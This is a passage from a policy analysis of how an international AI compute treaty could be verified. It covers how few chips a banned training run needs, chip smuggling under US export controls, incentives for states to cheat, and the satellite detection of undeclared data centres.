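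Older chips also have less memory. Developers often estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this model, not counting intermediate results. No single chip in the table has nearly that much, so the developer has to split the model across at least 14 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 35 V100s of the larger, 32-gigabyte version. The run takes hundreds of chips anyway, so together they have enough memory.

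The links between older chips are slower too. A V100 can exchange 300 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, compared with 600 for an A100, 900 for an H100 and 1,800 for a B200. If slow links cut utilisation to 20 per cent, the A100 run would need about 1,030 chips and 0.8 megawatts. Combining different makers' chips is harder still. Cunningham points out that Chinese makers' processors differ in their software, communication systems and number formats, and that there is little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model on a mix of them.

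Breakdowns would also interrupt training. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites the logbook that Meta kept while training its OPT language model. On a cluster of 128 servers, which held about 1,000 A100s, the team could not train for more than a day or two before a failure that somebody had to find and fix. If failures rise in proportion to the number of machines, a cluster of 515 A100s would stop every two to four days. These stops would be a nuisance, but developers save copies of a model as they train it and restart from the latest one. Good public figures on how AI chips fail as they age are scarce. A project that expected to lose a fifth of its A100s before the end could start with about 640. Its staff would have to do the repairs, since a secret project could hardly ask Nvidia for help.

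### Plenty of old chips

Old chips make up a small and shrinking part of the world's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If it had always grown at that rate, chips more than three years old would make up about 6 per cent of all computing power ever sold (1 ÷ 2.5^3). The real share is probably lower, because sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and some old chips no longer work.

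But a small share can still be a lot of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers legally bought about 198,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. Together they equal about 100,000 H100s (8-bit), less than 4 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks China can use, including chips abroad. They would still be enough for about 600 simultaneous runs of 10^24 FLOP. The estimate doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out, and the number of A100s sold to China is uncertain, but even half as many chips would be enough for about 300 runs.

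An owner usually replaces a chip because a newer one earns more from the same building and power supply. The old chip may still work, and can be sold, moved to a less demanding job or stored. AI developers have often used old hardware even when they had no need to hide. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, an analysis of 95 training runs, found that the average run used a chip released two and a half years earlier. The developers got about half as much computing for their money as they would have from the best chip available.

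The MIRI draft deals with old chips by testing a cluster's memory as well as its computing speed. A cluster must be registered if it exceeds 16 H100s on either measure, and Scher and colleagues put the memory of 16 H100s at 1,280 gigabytes. Under the speed test alone, anyone could keep 50 unregistered A100s, but at 80 gigabytes each, 17 of them exceed the memory limit.

### What developers have trained on weaker hardware

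Meta trained its large language model OPT on A100s. A cluster of about the same size as Meta's, running at 40 per cent utilisation, could perform 10^24 FLOP in three months.

The evidence is stronger for the chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export controls. The A800 and H800 have slower links than the A100 and H100 but do arithmetic about as fast, and Nvidia could sell them in China until October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in roughly two months, using about three times as much compute as the MIRI draft would allow. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of its best chips at the time. A developer would need about 1,100 H20s to perform 10^24 FLOP in 180 days, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1.5 million of them.

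The evidence on Huawei's Ascend chips has changed a good deal in the past year. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese developers had used Western hardware for more than 90 per cent of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024. Huawei had trained some models on Ascends, but its published runs used only several thousand chips. Developers complained that Huawei's software was unstable and poorly documented.

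Then, in 2026, the Chinese delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, which keeps down the compute:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

That is ten times the MIRI draft's limit. Meituan didn't name the chip, but said it had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham takes this to rule out the Ascend 910C, with 128 gigabytes, and the newer 950 series, leaving the 64-gigabyte 910B or something similar. Meituan published neither the run's duration nor its utilisation, so Cunningham estimated that it took 33 days. The estimate assumes the 30 per cent utilisation that Huawei reported for an earlier model, Pangu Ultra, on about 6,000 Ascends, and adds an allowance for failures and restarts.

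There is less evidence about how DeepSeek's V4 was trained. Reuters reported that Ascend chips did some of the training. Cunningham notes that this could refer to the model's later refinement, and that nobody has established whether Ascends did the pre-training, the long initial stage. DeepSeek still appears to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

Huawei is well behind commercially. Epoch AI says that the Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, a chip from 2022, and expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has eight to ten times the delivered training speed of a 910C or 950. These handicaps are serious in a race to build the largest model, but they matter much less for a run of 10^24 FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation, 285 of the 910Cs could do it in 180 days of uninterrupted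 running, and a single Huawei CloudMatrix system links 384 of them in 16 cabinets. Based on Cunningham's figure of 23 megawatts for 16,000 Ascends, the 285 chips would draw about 0.4 megawatts, the same as the A100s.

Gaming cards are the weakest of these options. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the present boom, on two Nvidia gaming cards, but that took less than a millionth of 10^24 FLOP. Nobody has publicly documented a run near the MIRI draft's limit on gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 from 2022 has 24 gigabytes of memory and about a sixth of an H100's 16-bit speed. About 1,000 of them would be enough for the run at 40 per cent utilisation, but they lack the fast direct links of AI chips. If the slower links halved utilisation, the run would need about 2,000 cards, which would draw around 0.9 megawatts, not counting the rest of the computers.

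Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that consumer hardware is not a practical way around a treaty. It cites Plan A, a proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, which estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. No government could secretly borrow that many. But the estimate is for a frontier model trained on devices scattered around the world, so it doesn't rule out training on 2,000 good gaming cards in one building. The MIRI draft would also have to settle whether such cards count as AI chips. It defines AI chips as ones designed primarily for AI, but its examples include graphics processors in general, and Scher and colleagues say the definition needs to be more precise.

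### The satellite model and its sixteen chips

A December 2026 news story shows what a very small cluster can do, though it is easy to read too much into it. CNBC reported that restricted Nvidia chips had helped train the AI of a satellite that targeted American military bases in the Middle East. Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company, made the satellite and sold it to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Chips Trained Satellite Targeting U.S. Bases* (2026).

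The company's researchers had described the training themselves more than a year earlier. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CGEarthEye*, present five models for interpreting satellite images, with between 22 million and 1.1 billion parameters. The models learned from 15 million images and then did well on standard tests such as recognising objects and spotting changes between two pictures. The work took 150 days on 16 A800s. At 40 per cent utilisation, which is an assumption, the chips would have done about this much computing:

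16 × 0.312 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 150 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is above the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires a developer to report a run, and about one-fortieth of the amount it bans. The 150 days may cover all five models, so perhaps no single model passed the reporting threshold. The draft requires a cluster to register only if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen A800s with 80 gigabytes each have exactly that much, so this cluster would not have had to register.

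The case shows that a commercial satellite operator found it worthwhile to run 16 older chips for five months. It doesn't establish that Iran used the model. The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) points out that the available records don't connect the model to the operation against the bases. The records also don't show that anyone broke the export rules, since a Chinese company could have bought A800s legally before October 2023. The case doesn't test whether training can be hidden, because the company published the number of chips and the length of the run. A specialised image model is also little evidence of whether 16 chips could produce a powerful general one.

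### How long a run is worth continuing

If a cheat can use fewer chips by training for longer, the smallest possible site depends on how long it is willing to train. Developers have had good reason to avoid training runs that last years, because someone who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first.

Sevilla and colleagues turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline D, and trains for the last T years before it. The computing that a dollar buys grows at a continuous yearly rate g, so by the starting date, D − T, it has grown by a factor of e^(g(D − T)). The total computing per dollar by the deadline is then proportional to

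e^(g(D − T)) × T

A longer run has more time, but its chips are older. The product is largest when T = 1/g. Better software and rising budgets are further reasons to wait, so their growth rates are added to that of hardware:

T = 1 ÷ (ln hardware growth + ln software growth + ln spending growth)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, which converts a yearly growth factor into a continuous rate. Take hardware that gives 1.37 times as much performance per dollar each year, software that becomes three times as efficient, and budgets that grow 3.5-fold:

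T = 1 ÷ (0.315 + 1.099 + 1.253) ≈ 0.375 years, or 4.5 months

In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and the cost of training by a factor of 3.5. If software still improves threefold a year, the result falls only slightly, to 4.4 months.

Under a treaty that worked, all three rates would probably drop, because there would be fewer new chips, limits on research and little open spending on large models. The table shows how this could change the size of a hidden cluster. The rates for the slowed world are illustrative, not a forecast.

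| Case | Hardware | Software | Spending | Longest useful run | H100s for 10^24 FLOP in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months | 210 |
| November 2026 rates, software at 3× | 1.49× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.4 months | 220 |
| November 2026 rates, software at 10× | 1.49× | 10× | 3.5× | 3.0 months | 320 |
| Slowed world | 1.05× | 1.4× | 1.03× | 2.4 years | 33 |
| Slowed world, no way to get more chips | none | 1.4× | none | 3.0 years | 27 |

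In the slowed world, 33 H100s would be enough, and their servers would draw about 43 kilowatts. The last row describes a government that hid a stock of chips before the treaty began and can't safely add to it. Waiting won't get it better hardware, so its only reason to delay is better software. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s is about half of what a cheat willing to wait would need, so by this measure the limit is tight but not absurdly so.

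In a comment under *The longest training run* (2022), Besiroglu wrote that the results suggested nobody would be surprised by highly capable models trained for years in secret. That was reasonable when progress was fast, because a secret run would be out of date before it finished. A treaty that slowed everyone else down would remove much of this protection.

The formula is a rough guide, and its inventors have revised it. A company can add new chips partway through a run, which makes rising budgets a much weaker reason to wait, so Epoch AI left spending out of a later version and got 8.6 months. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation that allows for new chips during the run but not new methods. With their original growth rates, it gives 10.2 months.

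*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* makes a more basic objection. New chips arrive in jumps every year or two, so a developer who delays by a few months often gains nothing. Chips also keep their value after a run ends, which the formula leaves out. Developers in the paper's data who trained for longer did not seem to be giving up better hardware, and the paper concludes with more than 95 per cent confidence that the formula doesn't describe how they chose the length of their runs. It still finds most of the upper limits plausible, and the longest run in its data lasted six months.

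The formula is therefore more useful as a warning than as a prediction. A secret project might stop early because its leaders wanted results, or because each extra month raised the risk of a leak. It might also run longer than the formula suggests, because developers can keep training a saved model with improved methods.

### The same ability from less compute

Software has the largest effect on these results after spending, and it also changes what 10^24 FLOP can buy. Algorithmic progress means that developers find better model designs, training methods and data, so that a given level of ability takes less compute. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years it is

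Compute needed = original compute ÷ a^t

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but does substantially better on a common test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this and similar cases to estimate that training efficiency improves two to five times a year.

Estimates of the general rate vary widely. The usual figure, which the MIRI draft also uses, is about threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches a similar figure from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, but this measures efficiency in running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's best guess for training, including the refinement after the main run, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

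MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. From the slopes of these lines, it estimates that the compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages them. This method measures how little compute latecomers need to match what others have already done, which is probably what a cheat would try to do. But Epoch AI warns that lines like these are often based on a handful of models and can give absurd results.

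The differences matter a great deal within a few years. Take an ability that needs 10^24 FLOP when a treaty is signed, and so 160 H100s for 180 days. Three years later, it would need:

- 59 H100s if methods improved 1.4-fold a year
- 6 H100s if they improved threefold a year
- one H100 for about a month if they improved tenfold a year

In the last two cases the cheat no longer has a site to hide, so a verifier could find every undeclared cluster and still miss the model. Six H100s are few enough that the draft lets anyone keep them unregistered, and a month of training on one H100 is also below the threshold for reporting a run.

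Progress in training efficiency may be slower under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help large runs much more than small ones. In one comparison with an older design, the transformer reduced the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If most progress is like this, developers with small clusters gain less from it, and a ban on large runs would slow the measured rate of progress for everyone. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a related conclusion using a model in which research on methods itself depends on compute.

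Neither result is strong enough to base a treaty on. The experiments on the transformer stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI draft's limit, and the figures for larger runs are extrapolations. They also leave out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent progress. A small secret project could benefit from better data too, particularly if it could use text written by existing stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute.

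## Judging who has reason to hide, now and under a limit

A few hundred chips may be enough for a forbidden training run, but whoever has them must also want the model badly enough to break the rules. Today's data-centre owners are a poor guide to who would break them, because no treaty limits training yet and so they have no forbidden runs to hide.

### Why companies build in the open

Keeping all the chips on one site is cheaper and faster than scattering them. The owner needs one grid connection, one cooling system and one team of technicians, and the chips spend less time waiting for each other's results. A company that spread 100 megawatts of equipment over a hundred small sites would have to find a hundred buildings with a megawatt to spare, then staff and guard them all, and its training would probably be slower.

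A large site is also hard to keep secret because it involves so many outsiders. A utility has to know about any customer it supplies with 100 megawatts, and builders normally need permits from the local authority. xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis without permits, but it did so to save time, not to hide the site.

Owners of the largest sites spend billions of dollars before they earn anything, and their lenders and shareholders want to hear about progress. Oracle reports how many megawatts are in operation at Abilene. Khazna apparently overstated its progress in Ajman, which a company trying to hide would not do. Publicity also helps win customers, and local politicians like having a big project to point to.

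The secrets companies keep are mostly about who uses a building and what is inside it. Meituan, for example, did not disclose which chips it had used for LongCat 2.0. Few owners publish the number of chips at each site, because that would help rivals work out the owners' costs and plans. Companies can keep all of this secret without hiding the building. Huawei's site at Horinger is in plain view, but outsiders know only roughly how much computing it can do.

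An owner's refusal to discuss chips or tenants is weak evidence of cheating, because honest owners often refuse too. A cheat can therefore refuse without attracting much suspicion. If a treaty required every owner to report these details in confidence to the monitoring body, a refusal would look much more suspicious than it does now.

### What a limit would change

Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, a company could still run a huge data centre for permitted work, such as running existing models for customers, but it would have to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Proof that an undeclared cluster above that size existed would therefore be proof of a breach, whatever its chips were doing. Anyone who built one would have to hide it or pass it off as something else.

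A limit could also make a secret lead last longer. Suppose that one developer trains a model with ten times as much compute as its rivals have used. The time they need to catch up is

Years to catch up = ln 10 ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

At the recent growth rates used earlier to calculate the longest useful run, better hardware, better software and bigger budgets together improve what rivals can do about 14-fold a year, so they catch up in about ten months. If a treaty holds their compute at the limit, they can close the gap only with better software. That takes 2.1 years if software improves threefold a year, and 6.8 years if it improves 1.4-fold. This calculation assumes that the cheat stops after one run and that its rivals can't copy the model.

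A small secret run might still not be worth the risk. People can already download models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so a cheat that went just over that limit soon after the treaty began might end up with a worse model than it could get for free. It would do better to continue training an existing model. The draft bans doing that with more than 10^23 FLOP, an amount that 16 H100s could reach in about 180 days. But to get far ahead of everyone else, a cheat would probably need a run many times over the limit, and so a larger site.

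Companies in countries that had signed would usually have the least to gain from hiding training. They make money from a large model by selling access to it, and customers and competitors would soon ask how a company had trained a model much better than the limit allowed. Without a legal way to sell such models, companies would lose most of the commercial reward for building ever larger training sites. A company could use a forbidden model privately, for trading or its own research, but any employee who knew about it could report it. The most common breach might be an oversight, such as a university failing to register three old eight-chip servers. Inspectors would have to sort through many such cases to find the few serious ones.

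A government that had signed the treaty would not need customers for a secretly trained model, because its armed forces and intelligence services could use the model without admitting that it existed. They already have classified budgets and guarded sites. The government could also get a company to do the work by promising not to prosecute it. The cost would hardly matter, since the 160 H100s for a six-month run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $5 million at 2025 prices. The main risk would be losing the treaty. If the government's rivals found out, they might resume training with all their declared hardware, and its few hundred hidden chips would be little help against their millions.

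A state that never signed the treaty would not violate it by building openly. It might attract developers who could no longer work elsewhere, so the commercial reward for scale could rise there while falling in member countries. The state would have reason to hide a site if members threatened it with sanctions or sabotage. If they only refused to sell it chips, it could leave the buildings visible and hide how it got the hardware.

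### When cheating pays

A simple model shows how likely detection has to be before it deters a cheat. Let p be the chance that others detect the violation, G the cheat's gain if they don't, and L its loss if they do. On average, the cheat can expect

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating doesn't pay when this is below zero, which happens when

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent. If the gain is ten times the loss, it has to exceed 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent. If the loss is ten times the gain, it has to exceed only about 9 per cent. Two people who agree on how good the satellites and inspectors are can therefore disagree about whether they are good enough, if they estimate the gain and the loss differently.

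G and L are also the cheat's own estimates. A government that expects a forbidden model to give it a lasting military advantage will put G very high. One that shares MIRI's fears about superintelligent AI would see no gain in building it, so it would not need to be deterred.

Both G and p tend to rise with the size of the run. A hundred chips are fairly easy to hide but may not achieve much, while a hundred thousand could achieve a great deal, but a rival would probably find them. The worst case for a treaty is a run of intermediate size, where the model is already valuable and the site is still hard to find. Nobody has measured how G and p grow, so nobody can calculate that size from the formula.

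It also assumes that punishment follows detection. A government that catches a rival cheating may keep quiet to protect its spies, or may decide that a confrontation would be too damaging. If the cheat keeps its gain whenever nobody punishes it, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of punishment after detection has to exceed G ÷ (G + L) to deter cheating. With equal gain and loss and a 30 per cent chance of punishment, even certain detection would not be enough.

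Fear of other cheats raises the threshold too. Suppose that a government sees a chance r that its rival is secretly training a forbidden model, and that it would suffer a loss F if the rival got ahead. If a secret programme of its own would prevent that loss for as long as it stayed hidden, the condition becomes

p > (G + rF) ÷ (G + rF + L)

If G equals L, F is twice as large as L and there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival is cheating, the threshold rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to be suspicious of each other, so r could be high on both sides even if both were honest. Better verification would then help by raising p for a cheat and lowering r for everyone else.

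The model treats a state as a single decision-maker, although the officials who want a secret programme may not be the ones who would be held responsible for it. It also treats cheating as all or nothing, but a government could hide some chips as insurance and leave them switched off unless the treaty collapsed. Those chips would use no power and give off no heat, and the government might expect a milder punishment if someone found them. Finally, p is the chance of detection over the whole life of a project, so it rises the longer the project runs.

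### The export controls on AI chips

American export controls have already given people a reason to hide AI chips. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20.

Buyers wanted the banned chips so much because the best of them was about seven times as good for training as the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China, and two to three times as good as the best Chinese one (Grunewald and Fist, 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*).

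The risks were small by comparison. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its 2024 enforcement budget was $55 million, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that the smugglers in three reported cases made more than twice that in profit. A smuggler could set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators might need years to find out what it was for.

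Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (8-bit) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips for sale inside China.

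For the supply-chain calculation, the researchers added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. Then they scaled it up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that outsiders detect about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. That assumption is a guess that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

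The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, the researchers assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, they estimated a total of about 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years.

The two results are fairly close, but each depends on a guess about unobserved trade. Epoch AI averages them, which produces a range narrower than either original, and too narrow if both guesses are wrong in the same direction. Other estimates offer only limited support. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents falls well within the range, but ChinaTalk started from an estimate by Grunewald and Fist, whose method Epoch AI also adapted for its count of dealers.

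A detection rate of one in four would be a weak deterrent. By the formula, smuggling is worth the risk at that rate unless the smuggler expects to lose at least three times as much if caught as it would gain if not. The comparison is rough, because the share of smuggled chips that outsiders notice isn't the same as one smuggler's risk of being caught. Investigators also tend to discover a scheme after many of the chips have gone.

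### Dummy servers and missing chips

The largest criminal case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. According to the indictment, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), Sun helped set up "dummy" servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the real ones, which had already gone to China. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice.

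On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. They allege that he financed server purchases for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and its customers, and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Shao and Chang are fugitives. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Megaspeed. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. Megaspeed said in November that its business was lawful.

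Apart from Sun's guilty plea, these remain allegations. The amount that reached China is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the March indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers there, although other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

Megaspeed had attracted attention before the new charges. Press reports said it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's checks of its sites had found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The gap of about 50,000 is large, but it doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress in early December that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. The company is now examining possible export violations, according to The Straits Times.

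The December charges may also affect the smuggling estimate. In April Epoch AI counted Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, with about 141,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents, because they appeared to involve different companies and suppliers. If some of the same chips were in both cases, Epoch's list counts them twice. If all of Megaspeed's chips were also in the Super Micro case, the list's total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000. The calculation based on dealers would not change.

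### Renting chips abroad

For years Chinese companies could also use the banned chips by renting time on them in other countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) described this as legal in May 2026, even for chips in the United States. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

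Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips far too few to train a new frontier model, but they would be more than enough for a run that the MIRI draft bans. If they were as fast as B200s and reached 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in under six days. Tencent's 15,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

The American government may have had reasons to leave this route open. Leaving it open kept customers for American technology and left Washington a restriction it could threaten to impose later. It may also have let American intelligence agencies see some of China's AI development. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably preferred data centres in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

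Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion likely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes an exception for buyers with American headquarters, subject to reporting.

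Before the rule, a data centre in Malaysia had little legal reason to disguise a Chinese tenant, but one that wants more American chips may now have a strong reason. The deception would be in the contracts, and the building would look the same from above. Tan had already warned that customers could hide their identities behind shell companies and divide a large training job among several data centres.

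A compute treaty could leave a similar gap. A government that had signed could secretly rent undeclared chips in a country that hadn't. Inspectors could then search all of the first country's territory without finding the chips it was using.

### How far the comparison goes

Smugglers have mostly hidden who was buying the chips and where they were going. Grunewald and Fist describe a company in eastern China that ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a local company with its own website. The broker also rented space in a real data centre there, which nobody had to hide, to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

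The owners inside China had even less reason to hide. Chinese law doesn't forbid reselling chips that America has restricted, and Grunewald and Fist found 132 advertisements for them on three Chinese websites, though some may have been fake. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also limit what American export officers can investigate there, so a buyer could probably install smuggled chips in an ordinary data centre without much fear of an American inspection.

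If the 660,000 H100-equivalents were all H100s, their servers would draw about 860 megawatts, five times the current IT power of Horinger. Newer chips would need somewhat less power. Epoch AI estimated the number of H100-equivalents from court documents and market reports, without locating the buildings that house the chips. Many of the chips may be in data centres that are visible in satellite images.

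Smuggling under the export controls is good evidence that people will conceal AI chips on a large scale when a rule makes it profitable, but almost no evidence of whether anyone can hide a large data centre from a government that is looking for it. A state that broke a compute treaty would have to hide both the chips and the site, and its opponents would have intelligence services as well as a few export officers. But the state would have advantages that smugglers lacked, including control over local permits, police and the press.

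The dummy servers are a more direct warning for a treaty. If the allegations are true, the people behind the scheme expected an inspector to mistake imitations for real servers. A treaty inspector who only counted the servers in a rack could make the same mistake, so a chip registry would need a way to confirm that each listed chip was present and working.

Smuggled chips would also be a problem on the day a treaty took effect. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of Epoch AI's range, could support about 1,800 six-month training runs of 10^24 FLOP each at once. China's government could declare them along with its other chips, but it may not know where they all are, and owners who have spent years concealing their purchases from the US government might be slow to report them to an international inspector.

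## Searching for undeclared sites

A verifier who suspects that a country has undeclared AI sites has to look for them among its warehouses, factories, offices, mines and military bases. Smaller AI sites show weaker signs, and a larger number of ordinary buildings show the same signs.

*How to Catch a GPU* describes how this happens even when nobody is hiding anything. The table combines the paper's account of cooling equipment with two power figures, the paper's own 1 kilowatt per H100 and the 1.3 kilowatts used in earlier calculations.

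| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Many large chillers or cooling towers | Ordinary large data centres, cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Smaller data centres, cryptocurrency mines, some factories |
| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
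| 100 | 0.1–0.13 MW | A few air-conditioning units | Nearly half of all commercial buildings in the US |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container and can be cooled by ordinary commercial air conditioning. The 160 H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months would fit in two such containers.

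*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts. Its main evidence is a single test of software that classifies satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, even though their owners weren't hiding them. Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites below 10 megawatts, while a state trying to hide a site might be able to conceal a larger one. The paper doesn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

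### How many data centres there are to check

The usual estimate is that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. It comes from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who gave a range of 335 to 1,325. They warned that they had probably undercounted, because they lacked data on Chinese sites and on companies' private ones.

The number is almost certainly higher now. Most of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database opened after the 2023 estimate, and China is on course to nearly double its data-centre capacity within five years, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, though some may draw less than 10 megawatts because Chinese officials define these categories by the number of racks. Nobody seems to have published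 a new world count, but a verifier should probably plan for well over 1,000 sites.

Most of the unlisted data centres a verifier found would have nothing to do with AI. AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity in 2024, so the verifier would still need to learn what was in each one.

### Construction and excavation

A new site is easiest to notice during construction, which radar satellites can follow even at night and through cloud. But a half-finished shed of 2,000 square metres could just as well be a warehouse. If the owner uses an existing building, as xAI did in Memphis, there may be little construction to see.

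Tunnels are harder to find. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a research group used commercial satellite images to find new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. But the group already knew where to look, and a nationwide search would also turn up similar heaps of rock from mines, railway tunnels and hydroelectric schemes.

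The Chinese internet company Tencent has an underground data centre in Guizhou province that gives an idea of how much digging such a site takes. The South China Morning Post describes a 51-hectare site with more than 30,000 square metres of tunnelled space inside a hill 100 metres high. Its five entrances are each about 15 metres high and have two floors. If the 30,000 square metres include both floors and the tunnels are as high as the entrances, the builders removed roughly 225,000 cubic metres of rock, enough to fill 90 Olympic swimming pools.

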